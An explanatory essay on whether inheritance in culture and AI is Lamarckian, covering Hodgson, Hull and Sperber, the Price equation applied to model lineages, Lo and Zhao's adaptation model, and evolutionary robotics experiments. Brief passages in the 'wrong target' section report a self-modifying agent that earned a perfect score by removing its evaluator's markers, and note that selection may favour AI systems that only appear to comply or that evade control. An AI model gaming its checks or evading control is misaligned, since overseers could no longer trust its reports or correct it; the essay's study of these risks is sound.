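Passing on something acquired during life is not enough to make inheritance Lamarckian. Hodgson's *Social Evolution is Lamarckian* gives the example of a dog that catches fleas and gives some to another dog. The first dog acquired the fleas during its life and passed them on, as people do with colds, but no biologist would call either case Lamarckian inheritance.

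Hull and Hodgson use the distinction between genotype and phenotype to exclude fleas and colds from Lamarckian inheritance. The genotype is an organism's set of genetic instructions, and the phenotype is the organism that develops from them. Lamarckian inheritance requires a change in the phenotype to alter the organism's own genotype, which then passes to its offspring. Hodgson argues that ideas don't meet this requirement, whether they are treated as genes or as traits. If ideas are the genes of culture, a person who learns one has received a gene rather than someone's acquired trait. If ideas are traits, they spread from one phenotype to another without going through any instructions, which counts as infection rather than Lamarckian inheritance.

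The argument is valid, but it rules out less than it seems to. A dog does nothing to improve its fleas before passing them on, whereas a teacher may spend years improving a method before showing it to anyone. Hull could describe the improved method as a cultural gene that the teacher has altered. Pupils would still receive the result of the teacher's learning, which was Gould's point, so he and Hull disagree here mainly about the word "Lamarckian".

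### Hodgson and Knudsen's two steps

Hodgson and Knudsen develop Hull's objection through an imaginary planet where each generation of giraffes has longer necks than the last. Visiting economists call this Lamarckian evolution, but biologists on Earth point out problems. If calves inherited their mothers' exact physical state, they would have adult-length necks at birth and would not fit in the womb. They would also be born with their mothers' rheumatism and failing eyesight. Calves must therefore inherit a tendency to grow a longer neck.

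Hodgson and Knudsen conclude that Lamarckian inheritance needs two steps. First, when a giraffe grows a longer neck during its life, that change must strengthen the giraffe's own instructions for growing a long neck. Then reproduction must pass on the strengthened instructions. The first step is hard because some process would have to find the instructions responsible for the neck and change only those, and a mistake might produce larger feet instead.

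Injuries are also a problem for Lamarckian inheritance, because most accidental changes to a body are harmful. A species that inherited all of them would soon struggle to survive, so natural selection would have to limit which acquired traits offspring could inherit. Hodgson and Knudsen therefore think that Lamarckian inheritance, where it exists, depends on Darwinian selection and cannot replace it.

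To apply the two steps to culture, they treat habits as the instructions and behaviour as the product. Suppose a violin teacher discovers a better way to hold the bow. With practice it becomes a habit, which is the first Lamarckian step. But a pupil copies what the teacher does in the lesson, and would learn the same thing if the teacher had first tried the new hold that morning. Hodgson calls forming the habit a "causal cul-de-sac" because it contributes nothing to the copying.

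That is a little too strong. Without the habit, the teacher might hold the bow the new way once and forget it, and most pupils would never see it. Habits matter to cultural inheritance because they keep behaviour available to copy. Hodgson and Knudsen's final position allows for some of this. They accept that behaviour can change a person's habits, and in *Agreeing on generalised Darwinism* (2011) they call the Lamarckian label misleading rather than strictly wrong.

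### Whether ideas copy at all

The anthropologist Dan Sperber questioned Gould and Hull's shared assumption that an idea in one mind produces a copy in another. Hodgson and Knudsen report the conditions for copying that he and others agreed on. The original must help cause the copy, the two must be alike in relevant respects, and the information that makes them alike must come from the original. Contagious laughter fails the last condition because the person who catches it already knew how to laugh.

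Sperber thought much of culture works similarly, with people rebuilding ideas from partial evidence rather than copying them. Someone who retells a folk tale usually remembers the outline and supplies the rest. If most people fill the gaps in the same way, versions of the tale come to resemble one another even if listeners have no preference among them. The stable forms that ideas drift towards are called attractors.

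This account works better for stories than for tools. *The cultural evolution of technology* points out that human tools are finely adapted to local conditions, which tendencies common to all human minds can't easily explain. A kayak, for example, has to suit a particular stretch of sea. People may well mentally reconstruct the design each time, but some process must also preserve the versions that work.

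### Lamarckian and Darwinian at the same time

In *Darwinism, Memes, and Creativity*, the philosopher Kronfeldner (2005) asked of any analogy between culture and biology whether the two are similar enough, whether the analogy helps explain cultural change, and whether it adds anything to what people already knew. Kronfeldner concluded that comparing ideas with genes was either wrong or trivial.

In 2007 Kronfeldner applied a similar analysis to the word "Lamarckian", which she thought combined three ideas: the inheritance of acquired traits, directed change, and transformation. Transformation means that a population evolves because its members themselves change, as when every giraffe stretches its neck, and not because some members are favoured over others. She argued that a population can evolve by selection among variants even if its members inherit acquired traits and new variants arise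 in response to a need. The Darwinian and Lamarckian models therefore conflict only on the third idea.

Hull had also denied that selection requires blind variation, and opposed putting "blind" or "random" before "variation" in its definition. The blog post *Unconstrained mutation predicts everything and is useless* (2013) replies that a theory still needs some limit on how new variants arise, or it will be compatible with any outcome. Buskes (2013) treats Lamarckian inheritance and guided variation as separate objections to a Darwinian view of culture, and thinks that view survives both. But scholars still disagree about whether selection has a central role in culture, as Baravalle (2021) describes in *Darwinism Without Selection*. This disagreement is one reason to think of processes as more or less Darwinian.

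### Three questions about AI

These arguments leave three questions that we can answer without the words "Lamarckian" or "Darwinian". Does a successor inherit what an earlier system learned? Do new variants arise in response to a need? Are the instructions separate from the thing built from them? For AI, the answers depend on what passes from one system to the next.

| What passes on | Does it carry what a system learned? | Do changes respond to a need? | Is there a divide between instructions and product? |
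|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, unless the developer starts again from random weights. | Yes. Training adjusts them to improve a score. | Only after release. Training changes the weights, but ordinary use leaves them fixed. |
| Training data | Yes, if they include what people or models have worked out. | Partly. Developers select some data for correct answers and collect the rest in bulk. | Yes. Training builds a network from the data without altering them, though its outputs may join a later dataset. |
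| Code | Only if a person or an agent writes the lesson into the program. | Mostly. People and agents edit code for a purpose, but some search methods change it at random. | Yes. A program does not normally change its own code when it runs. |
| Notes | Yes, if another system reads them. | Yes. Agents write them to do better at a task. | A weak one. An agent that acts on a note can also rewrite it. |

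Trained weights come closest to the strict definition of Lamarckian inheritance. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever tendencies produced a model's high-scoring answers. This is Hodgson and Knudsen's first step, with the weights as instructions and the answers as behaviour, and copying the weights is their second. Unlike a giraffe, which has to develop in a womb and grow up, a successor network can also start exactly where its parent finished.

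Hodgson and Knudsen doubted that anything could readily translate a trait back into instructions unless each trait matched a single instruction, and they knew of no such case "in biology or elsewhere". Neural networks don't have this one-to-one match, since a single ability may depend on millions of weights. Developers instead use backpropagation, which calculates the direction to adjust each weight to improve the output. Many small adjustments build the ability into the weights. This sometimes damages other abilities, as in catastrophic forgetting, which resembles the biologists' worry about larger feet.

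Hull's objection is stronger for notes and distillation. A note that one agent writes and another reads is like an idea passing between people, so anyone who calls ideas the genes of culture should say the same of notes. In distillation, a teacher model may answer better than usual because it has a reference book open. A student trained on those answers may improve permanently, even though the teacher's weights never changed. Like the violin pupil, the student can learn from the teacher even if the teacher hasn't formed a habit.

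Sperber's doubts apply to distillation too. Computers copy files exactly, but a student model has to rebuild the teacher's skill in its own weights. If the student has already learned most of the skill from other text, a few of the teacher's answers may only trigger an ability it already had, as one person's laughter triggers another's. A developer who sees the student's score jump could then wrongly conclude that it inherited the ability from the teacher.

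Even for weights, whether "Lamarckian" fits depends on what counts as a lifetime. If a model's lifetime covers all of training, each update is something the model learns. Soubki and colleagues instead treated a model's possible answers as the population and each update as a generation, so the same update is selection among answers. Neither description is wrong, and the resulting weights are the same under both.

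By Kronfeldner's standards, "Lamarckian" describes copied weights well but adds little, because engineers already know that a model trained further from existing weights starts with the old model's abilities. It is more useful to ask how much of a given improvement comes from inherited learning and how much from some models being copied more than others.

### Separating selection from inherited learning

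The Price equation, which Hendrycks used in his argument about selfish AI, can answer this. Hodgson and Knudsen note that Price's account of selection doesn't rely on the distinction between genotype and phenotype, so researchers can use it without first deciding what counts as AI's genes. With *w* as the actual number of copies that each model leaves, and *w̄* as the average number, the equation is:

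Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

The first term again measures selection, and the second measures transmission, weighted by number of copies. *z* is the percentage of tasks a model can solve at the start of its life.

Suppose one model solves 40 per cent of tasks and leaves one copy, while another solves 60 per cent and leaves three. The average success rate is 50 per cent, and the average number of copies is 2. The covariance is the average of *w* times *z*, minus the product of the two averages:

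(1 × 40 + 3 × 60)/2 − 2 × 50 = 10

Dividing by 2 gives 5 percentage points from selection. Now suppose that both models learn during their lives, so every copy starts 10 points above its parent's starting score. The average of *w* times Δ*z* is (1 × 10 + 3 × 10)/2 = 20, and dividing by 2 gives 10 points from transmission. Together, selection and transmission raise the average by 15 points, from 50 to 65 per cent. Averaging the copies' scores directly gives the same answer, since one solves 50 per cent and three solve 70.

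Selection accounts for a third of the improvement and inherited learning for the rest. If the copies had inherited none of the learning, the average would have risen only to 55 per cent. If both models had left two copies each, learning alone would have raised it to 60 per cent. Both processes can therefore operate at the same time, and an improvement in the average alone is not evidence for either.

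The weighting matters when models don't all gain equally. If the weaker model's only copy gained 20 points and the stronger model's three copies gained nothing, the average gain per parent would still be 10 points. But transmission would add only 5 points to the average, because three of the four copies had not improved. The new average would be 60 per cent.

The transmission term includes every difference between parents and copies, whatever its cause. A copy might score higher because it has better tools, or a student model might score lower because it reproduced its teacher's skill badly. To measure the part that comes from inherited learning, a developer could make copies from the weights saved before and after a model learned something, and test both sets under the same conditions.

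The division into shares also covers only one generation at a time. Suppose two models start at 50 per cent, one gains 20 points by learning, and each leaves one copy that inherits whatever its parent learned. All of the change in that generation comes from transmission. If the copy at 70 per cent then leaves three copies and the copy at 50 leaves one, selection adds 5 points in the next generation. A researcher who measured only that second generation would miss that the difference selection acted on came entirely from learning.

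Researchers have seldom measured fitness or heritability in human culture. Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, observes that journals of sociology and history are not full of such calculations, even though Darwinian theories of culture have been around for some forty years. AI developers have an easier task, because they can save every version of a model, give each one the same tests and record which earlier version it came from. Counting copies is harder once a model is public, since its developer can't see every computer that runs it or every new model that learns from its answers.

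## How much faster adaptation is when learning is inherited

The Price equation can divide a measured improvement between selection and inherited learning, but it can't predict how fast either would work. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model that can. In its main example, a population that adapts to a sudden change by selection alone takes about 145 generations to recover 99 per cent of the growth it lost. Adding inherited learning reduces this to about 22 generations, and also adding a search among variants reduces it to about 6. These differences depend heavily on the assumptions that the right behaviour is rare at the start and that learning always moves towards it.

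### Why matching the odds is the best behaviour

The model builds on one from Brennan and Lo (2012), *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, in which animals nest either in a valley or on a plateau. The sun shines in 75 per cent of generations and kills all the young on the plateau. In the other generations it rains, and all the young in the valley drown. Each parent that chose the right place has three offspring.

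An individual does best by always nesting in the valley. In Brennan and Lo's simulation, ten animals that did so had almost 16 million descendants after 13 generations. Then it rained, and they all died. Another ten chose the valley with a probability of 75 per cent and passed on this habit. They had only 31,149 descendants after 13 generations, but about 174 million after 25.

Lo and Zhao's model has the same structure. In each generation, action *a* succeeds for everyone with probability *p*, and otherwise action *b* does. Individuals that chose the successful action leave *m* offspring each, and the rest leave none. If every individual chooses *a* with probability *f*, a large population multiplies by *mf* when *a* succeeds and by *m*(1 − *f*) when *b* does.

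These factors multiply over time. If *a* succeeds in six generations out of ten, the population multiplies by *m*¹⁰ × *f*⁶ × (1 − *f*)⁴ over those ten generations. Leaving out *m*¹⁰, which is the same for every behaviour, this comes to 0.00098 if *f* is 0.5, 0.00119 if it is 0.6, 0.00095 if it is 0.7, and zero if it is 1. The best *f* equals the probability that *a* succeeds. To prove this for any probability *p*, Lo and Zhao take the average logarithm of the growth factor, which is log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*). Its slope is *p*/*f* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which is zero only when *f* equals *p*.

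The growth that a population loses by behaving in any other way is the difference between this average at *p* and at *f*:

*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard information-theory measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares the true odds with the population's choices and is zero only if they match. If *p* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.4, the divergence is 0.081 in natural logarithms, so a population that matches the odds grows on average about 8 per cent more per generation. For small errors, the loss is close to (*f* − *p*)²/(2*p*(1 − *p*)), so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter.

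### Three ways to adapt

In the main example, the probability that *a* succeeds shifts permanently from 0.40 to 0.60. One individual in 10,000 already chooses *a* with probability 0.60, and its descendants form the adapted lineage. The rest belong to an outdated lineage that still chooses *a* with probability 0.40. The population's loss depends only on its average behaviour, so the population can recover if either the adapted lineage spreads or the outdated lineage changes its behaviour.

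In the Darwinian version, neither lineage changes its behaviour. When *a* succeeds, 60 per cent of the adapted lineage reproduces but only 40 per cent of the outdated one, so the ratio of adapted to outdated individuals rises by half. When *b* succeeds, the ratio falls by a third, which cancels one rise. To cut the loss to 1 per cent of its starting value, the successes of *a* must outnumber those of *b* by 29. Since *a* succeeds 60 per cent of the time and *b* 40 per cent, this lead grows by an average of 0.2 per generation, so the population needs 145 generations.

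In the long run, the outdated lineage's share shrinks at a rate of Δ, the adapted lineage's growth advantage, which is 0.081 here. Because the loss depends on the square of the error, the loss shrinks at twice that rate, 2Δ or 0.162, which is about 15 per cent per generation.

In the Lamarckian version, the outdated lineage closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the new odds in each generation, and its offspring inherit what it learned. If λ is 0.10, the lineage's probability of choosing *a* rises from 0.40 to 0.42, then to 0.438. After 22 generations about a tenth of the gap is left, and therefore about a hundredth of the loss. In the long run, the loss shrinks at a rate of −2 log(1 − λ), or 0.211 per generation. The adapted lineage hardly matters, because its advantage disappears as the outdated lineage learns. Its share typically grows from 1 in 10,000 to only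 about 1.5 in 10,000.

In the agent-directed version, the outdated lineage also generates *n* variants of itself before it learns. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, between zero and ρ, and an external evaluator picks the best. With one variant and a ρ of 0.5, the variant closes a quarter of the gap on average, which would move the lineage from 0.40 to 0.45. Learning would then move it to 0.465.

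Searching adds 2*G*ₙ(ρ) to the Lamarckian rate, where *G*ₙ(ρ) is the average of −log(1 − ρ*U*) and *U* is the largest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1. With one variant (*n* = 1) and a ρ of 0.5, this average is 1 − log 2, or about 0.307, so searching adds about 0.61 and brings the total rate to 0.82.

| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Rate in the example | Generations to cut the loss to 10% | To 1% | To 0.1% |
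|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ | 0.162 | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | −2 log(1 − λ) | 0.211 | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2*G*ₙ(ρ) | 0.824 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |

Each additional variant helps less than the last. Ten variants cut the loss to 1 per cent in 3.9 generations and 20 variants in about 3.7. No number of variants could reach 1 per cent in fewer than three generations, because even the best variant closes at most half of the gap. This ceiling disappears if ρ is 1, because *G*ₙ is then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, which grows without limit.

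The agent's only control over this process is the number of variants it generates. Lo and Zhao calculate that if each variant costs 5 per cent as much as a generation of learning, the cheapest choice is nine variants when ρ is 1, five when ρ is 0.5, and three when ρ is 0.2. When ρ is 0.005, the agent should not search at all. An agent minimising cost therefore searches less on harder problems, where ρ is lower. An agent minimising only time should generate as many variants as it can, provided it can test them in parallel. Lo and Zhao compare this with OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in which roughly 10,000 agents reached a solution in about 88 hours.

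A generation in this model is one cycle of improvement, which can last much longer for some mechanisms than for others. Copying a file takes seconds, but a round of training may take months. In the example, the Lamarckian population loses its advantage if its generations last more than about 6.6 times as long as the Darwinian ones.

### When the right variant is rare or learning is slow

The adapted lineage takes about 115 of the 145 generations to reach half of the Darwinian population. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. Every tenfold reduction in the lineage's starting share adds log 10/Δ generations, or about 28, and a population that starts without the right behaviour never adapts. Learning avoids the delay because the outdated lineage can improve without being replaced by a better one.

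Much of the difference between 145 and 22 generations therefore comes from how rare adapted individuals are at the start. If one individual in ten had been adapted at the start, selection alone would have needed only 60 generations. Once the adapted lineage is common, the two mechanisms work at similar speeds. Cutting the loss from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes another 15 generations with selection alone and 11 with inherited learning.

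Inherited learning can be slower than selection alone. Lo and Zhao prove that it has the faster long-run rate only if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ), which is about 0.078 in the example. The Lamarckian population has selection as well as learning, but learning removes the difference that selection acts on. If λ is 0.01, the outdated lineage slowly improves until it grows almost as fast as the adapted one. The adapted lineage therefore stalls, typically at about 0.6 per cent of the population, and the rest of the gap closes only as fast as the outdated lineage learns. Cutting the loss to 1 per cent takes 223 generations, compared with 145 for selection alone.

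The threshold of 0.078 matters less than it appears to, because when λ is below it, the Darwinian population can still take a very long time to overtake the Lamarckian one. With a λ of 0.05, the Lamarckian population would cut its loss to 1 per cent of its starting value in about 46 generations. The Darwinian population would overtake it only after about 300 generations, when both losses would be less than a trillionth of their starting value. Inherited learning is slower to reach the 1 per cent target only if λ is below about 0.016.

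### Adapting to the wrong target

So far, the evaluator has picked the variant closest to the best behaviour. Lo and Zhao then suppose that the evaluator has the wrong target. In that case, search and learning both move the outdated lineage towards the wrong behaviour, although reproduction still depends on the real odds.

They prove that the lineage approaches the wrong target exactly as fast as it would have approached the right one. Its loss, measured against the real odds, settles at the divergence between those odds and the wrong target. Generating more variants only makes the loss reach that level sooner. The population recovers only because the adapted lineage, which keeps the right behaviour throughout, eventually outgrows the other. The long-run rate of this recovery is twice the remaining loss.

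Suppose the target is 0.55 when the real odds are 0.60. The remaining loss is 0.6 log(0.6/0.55) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.45), or about 0.0051 per generation. The lineage approaches the wrong target at a rate of 0.82, while selection corrects the error at a rate of about 0.010, about 80 times more slowly. The adapted lineage would need roughly 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half of the population. Bad luck would also make it lose ground in about 30 per cent of 100-generation periods, so its advantage would be hard to notice.

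The target of 0.55 is reasonably good, because moving there from 0.40 removes 94 per cent of the original loss. But the evaluator's scores would improve just as steadily with a much worse target. With a target of 0.30, the lineage's real loss would more than double, from 0.081 to 0.192. Selection corrects large errors sooner than small ones, and in this case the adapted lineage would reach half of the population in about 50 generations.

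Selection is the only remedy in the model because nobody in it can replace the evaluator. In practice people can, and Lo and Zhao recommend using independent tests and giving people the power to reject changes. They cite a self-modifying agent that earned a perfect score by removing the markers its evaluator relied on.

Selection on real outcomes also favours whatever spreads, which may not be what people want. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, study this problem in a model where helping people slows an AI lineage's own growth. If the benefits go to everyone, rival lineages also receive some of the support that those benefits enable people to give. Selection favours helpful lineages only if people direct enough of their support to them and the lineages still depend on it. If people judge AI systems inaccurately, strong penalties can favour systems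 that only appear to comply or that evade control.

### How much the assumptions matter

Lo and Zhao assume that learning always moves towards the right answer, without modelling how a learner would find it. Their companion paper with Thomas Brennan, *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), models a learner that counts how often each action has succeeded and matches its behaviour to those frequencies. After *t* generations, its average loss is about 1/(2*t*). This follows from the earlier formula, because a frequency estimated from *t* outcomes has an average squared error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*t*, and the loss is the squared error divided by 2*p*(1 − *p*).

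In the main example, such a learner would need more than 600 generations to cut the loss to 1 per cent of its starting value, even if it knew when the odds had changed. That is over four times as long as selection alone would take. It would be slower still if there were many kinds of situation, each with its own odds, because it would have to learn the odds for each kind separately. With 100 kinds, and one arising at random in each generation, the average loss would eventually be about 100 times as large as with one kind.

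Brennan and colleagues show that if a population starts with every possible behaviour in equal numbers, selection changes its average behaviour exactly as a learner that counts outcomes would change its own. Both use the same evidence, so neither has an advantage. In the main example, however, the Darwinian population eventually beats the counting learner because some of its members already have exactly the right behaviour. The Lamarckian population is faster still because Lo and Zhao built the right direction into its learning. Their model therefore shows how much it helps to inherit learning that is already accurate, but not how easily a system could acquire such learning.

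The assumption is more reasonable for AI systems that get plenty of feedback. A learner that observed 1,000 independent outcomes in one generation would have an average loss of about 0.0005, which meets the 1 per cent target. A coding agent with a large set of reliable tests may get this much feedback, but an agent whose decisions take years to prove right or wrong does not.

The fixed learning fraction is a related problem. A learner that counts outcomes moves less each time, because each new outcome is a smaller part of its experience. If it instead moved a tenth of the way towards each outcome, its behaviour would never settle, and its average loss in the main example would stay at roughly a third of the starting value. Giving recent outcomes more weight would be useful if the odds kept changing, since a learner that weighted all outcomes equally would respond slowly. A fixed fraction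 also rules out agents getting better at improving themselves, as Lo and Zhao acknowledge, or improvements becoming harder to find.

The odds in the model change only once, but Rivoire and Leibler's *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) covers surroundings that keep changing. In one version of their model, parents can pass on a mixture of the trait they inherited and the trait they developed. It is best for the developed trait to have no influence on what offspring inherit if conditions barely vary, or if each generation's conditions are unrelated to the last. Passing on acquired traits can help between these extremes, when conditions change but the parents' experience still helps predict what their offspring will face. Some simulations have also found that populations with inherited learning do worse when their surroundings keep changing.

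Matching the odds is the best behaviour only when everyone faces the same outcome. Brennan and Lo show that if each individual faces an independent risk, the fastest-growing population always chooses the action more likely to succeed. In the main example, the best behaviour would then change from never choosing *a* to always choosing it. Brennan and colleagues also consider mixed cases. If *a* succeeds 80 per cent of the time and everyone shares an outcome in half of the generations, the best probability of choosing *a* is 0.88. AI faces both kinds of risk, because a platform's new rule affects every copy of a model at once, while individual users judge the copies they use separately.

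Lo and Zhao leave out mutation, so they understate how fast selection would work. If one copy in a million switched to the right behaviour in each generation, the adapted lineage would take only about 135 generations on average to reach half of the population, even if it did not exist at the start. Mutants that moved only halfway to the right behaviour, to 0.50, would also help, because that behaviour avoids three-quarters of the loss.

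Other assumptions make selection look more reliable than it is. In the model, the population is so large that the adapted lineage can't die out by chance. In a population of 10,000, the one adapted individual would have a 48 per cent chance of leaving no offspring in the first generation. The adapted lineage also never learns, so a faulty evaluator can't move it away from the right behaviour. If a company trained all its models towards the same target of 0.55, none would still have the right behaviour, and the loss of 0.0051 per generation would be permanent unless mutation or a person reintroduced that behaviour. A company that relies on real-world results to expose a bad test therefore needs to keep some models it has not trained to pass that test.

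## Experiments with inherited learning in simulated animals and robots

In Lo and Zhao's model, learning always moves towards the right behaviour, but simulated animals and robots have to find that behaviour themselves. Since the 1990s, researchers have run such simulations with and without Lamarckian inheritance. Inherited learning usually produces better results in fewer generations, but it can lose its advantage when offspring differ too much from their parents, when surroundings change, or when a quick improvement prevents further progress.

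### How learning guides selection

Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) that learning can speed up evolution even if offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. They simulated 1,000 small neural networks, each with 20 connections that could be present or absent. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible arrangements worked. Selection alone can make almost no progress on such a problem, because a network with 19 correct settings leaves no more offspring than a network with none.

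In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, genes could fix a network's connections or leave them open to learning. At the start, each gene had a 25% chance of fixing its connection correctly, a 25% chance of fixing it incorrectly, and a 50% chance of leaving it open. Each network then tried up to 1,000 random settings for its open connections. A network that found the correct settings early left up to 20 times as many offspring as one that never found them.

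About three networks in 1,000 started with no wrong settings. If one of these had ten settings open, it had 1,024 possible combinations and a 62 per cent chance of finding the right one. With only five open, it had 32 combinations and was almost certain to succeed early. Networks with more correct genes therefore learned faster and left more offspring. Within 50 generations, the wrong settings had almost disappeared and the correct ones had become much more common.

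The simulated networks evolved through the Baldwin effect, because offspring inherited their parents' genes but not the settings their parents had guessed. Many settings remained open to learning, because a network with only a few left to guess gained little from having one more fixed by its genes.

### Passing on the solution or only the score

If the first successful network could have passed on its guesses, its offspring could have started with the answer. David Ackley and Michael Littman, computer scientists at the telephone research company Bellcore, tested this kind of inheritance and published *A Case for Lamarckian Evolution* in 1994. Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control* describes the experiment, which simulated about a million individuals on a computer with 16,000 processors. Each individual had a piece of code that served as its genes and a copy that served as its body, and only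 the body changed during its life.

Successful individuals passed on their original code in the Darwinian run and the improved copy in the Lamarckian run. The Lamarckian solutions were almost twice as good on the complicated problems that Ackley and Littman tried. Ackley and Littman didn't have to translate a body back into genes, because both were the same kind of code.

In the same year, Darrell Whitley, Scott Gordon and Keith Mathias compared Lamarckian inheritance with Baldwinian search. In Baldwinian search, a program improves each candidate solution and uses the improved version's score to decide whether the candidate survives, but passes on the unimproved version. *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026) reports that in such comparisons, Lamarckian search is usually faster on easy problems but more likely to get stuck at a poor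 solution, while Baldwinian search is often slower but more reliable on hard problems. Whitley's group analysed strings of only four digits, so Benito and colleagues extended the analysis to strings of any length.

Their problem uses a string of *n* zeros and ones, divided into blocks of *k* digits. The score rises with each block of all ones, counting from the left and stopping at the first unfinished block. In that block, however, each extra zero raises the score slightly. A program that improves the string one digit at a time will therefore usually fill the block with zeros and get stuck. It completes the block only if a single zero remains.

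Suppose the blocks have four digits and a program is stuck at 0000. A Darwinian program has to change all four digits in one mutation, because any smaller change lowers the score. A Lamarckian program needs to change only three, since learning changes the fourth. But if it changes one or two, learning turns the block back into 0000, and the offspring inherits the zeros. A Baldwinian program gives 0000, 1000 and 1100 the same score, because learning turns each into 0000, but its offspring inherits the block as it was before learning. The block can therefore drift from 0000 to 1000 and then to 1100 over several rounds. One more change produces 1110, which learning can turn into 1111.

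Benito and colleagues proved how the work grows with the length of the string. The last column of the table counts each learning step as *n* score calculations.

| Method | Rounds of mutation and selection | Calculations of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | *n*ᵏ⁺¹ | *n*ᵏ⁺¹ |
| Lamarckian | *n*ᵏ | At most *n*ᵏ⁺¹ |
| Baldwinian | *n*² | *n*⁴ |

Measured by the number of calculations, Baldwinian search is the slowest method for blocks of two, as fast as the others for blocks of three, and the fastest for longer blocks. Passing on what was learned is a disadvantage here because learning leads to a dead end that each generation then inherits.

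Benito and colleagues also tried the methods on two standard problems about networks of points. In one, a program had to choose as many points as possible without choosing any two that were linked. On one set of large random networks, the Darwinian program chose 30.7 points on average, the Lamarckian 37.8 and the Baldwinian 42.1. A specialised program chose 45.6. On the other problem, the Lamarckian and Baldwinian programs performed almost equally well, and both beat the Darwinian one. Each program could evaluate 40,000 candidates, but this limit did not include the computation used for learning, and the Baldwinian program took the longest to run.

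These results are consistent with Turney's view in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* that Lamarckian algorithms are not better than Baldwinian ones for most problems. Turney also complained that researchers paid too much attention to the benefits of learning and too little to its drawbacks.

### Robots that inherit their parents' controllers

In robot experiments, both the body and the controller, the program that moves the joints, can evolve. A controller that a parent has learned may therefore not suit a child with a different body. In *Lamarckian Evolution of Simulated Modular Robots* (2019), Jelisavcic, Glette and colleagues investigated whether inherited controllers could still give newborn robots a head start.

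In *Lamarck's Revenge*, Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023) evolved simulated robots with up to ten modules, such as bricks and hinges. Each robot had 40 seconds to reach two target points in order. Each new robot made 280 attempts to improve its controller before the program scored it. In the Lamarckian version, the program wrote the learned settings into the robot's genes. The genes had space for settings at every position a joint could occupy, so a child could use those that matched its own joints. In the Darwinian version, children inherited the settings their parent had before learning. Both versions added mutations.

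After 30 generations, the Lamarckian populations scored about 25 per cent higher than the Darwinian ones on average across 20 runs. They reached the Darwinian populations' final score by about generation 14, which saved 2.24 million learning attempts over the 20 runs. Lamarckian newborns also performed better before they had learned anything.

The variety of bodies fell faster in the Lamarckian populations, and children resembled their parents more closely. Luo and colleagues interpreted this as faster progress towards better bodies. The loss of variety could also be a disadvantage on a harder task, because the population has fewer alternatives to build on if its current designs stop improving.

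Inheritance can make up for a short period of learning. In *Integrating Sample Inheritance into Bayesian Optimization for Evolutionary Robotics*, de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) gave each robot only 30 attempts to learn to move forward. Without inheritance, learning was hardly better than trying 30 random controllers and keeping the best. Robots with inheritance first retried their parent's five best controllers, which left 25 attempts for new ones. Their gains from learning grew over the generations, so a lineage could accumulate skills that no single robot had time to learn.

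A second method passed on the results of all the parent's attempts as a guide, without retesting them on the child. This often helped, but retesting worked better overall. The benefit depended on how similar the child's body was to its parent's. Among children one structural change away from their parent, more outperformed the parent with inheritance than without it, but at two changes, fewer did.

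Muff, Miras and Eiben (2026), in *Limits of Lamarckian Evolution Under Pressure of Morphological Novelty*, tested the importance of similarity by rewarding new body shapes. They ran Darwinian and Lamarckian versions 20 times each under two scoring rules, with 50 generations per run and 1,000 learning attempts per robot. Under the first rule, only the distance a robot travelled counted, and the Lamarckian robots did better (*p* = 0.039). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4 per cent of the time. Under the second rule, distance was multiplied by a measure of how unusual the robot's body was, and the difference in distance was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.136).

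The second rule significantly reduced the distance travelled by Lamarckian robots (*p* = 0.016) but not by Darwinian ones (*p* = 0.071). This contrast is not clear-cut, because 0.071 is close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The tests on newborns are more convincing. Lamarckian newborns that closely resembled their parents travelled much further before learning than those that did not, whereas resemblance made little difference to Darwinian newborns. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that new body shapes weaken the benefit of inheritance, but not that they make inheritance harmful.

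### When surroundings change

An inherited controller can also stop working because the task has changed. Takahiro Sasaki and Mario Tokoro (1999) evolved neural networks in a simulated world where food could become poisonous, and varied how much of their parents' learning offspring inherited. De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) report in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* that populations that inherited less of this learning behaved more stably and adapted better. Ingo Paenke and colleagues (2007) also found that Lamarckian inheritance lost its advantage when the environment changed rapidly.

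Robot experiments seemed to contradict this. In *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments*, Luo, Miras and colleagues (2024) tested robots that started on flat or rugged ground, which changed zero, two or five times over 30 generations. The Lamarckian robots did better than the Darwinian ones in all six set-ups. In the hardest, which began on rugged ground and changed five times, their final average score was about 33 per cent higher. Their scores dropped suddenly when the ground changed from flat to rugged but recovered in the next generation, while the Darwinian robots' scores kept falling for another generation or two.

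Luo and colleagues also built physical versions of some of the best simulated robots. In the real world, robots from the Lamarckian populations lost about 35 per cent of their simulated performance, and those from the Darwinian populations lost about 47 per cent.

Even in the fastest-changing set-up, however, the ground changed only once every five generations. Most children therefore faced the same ground their parents had learned on, and Rivoire and Leibler's model also favours passing on acquired traits in such conditions.

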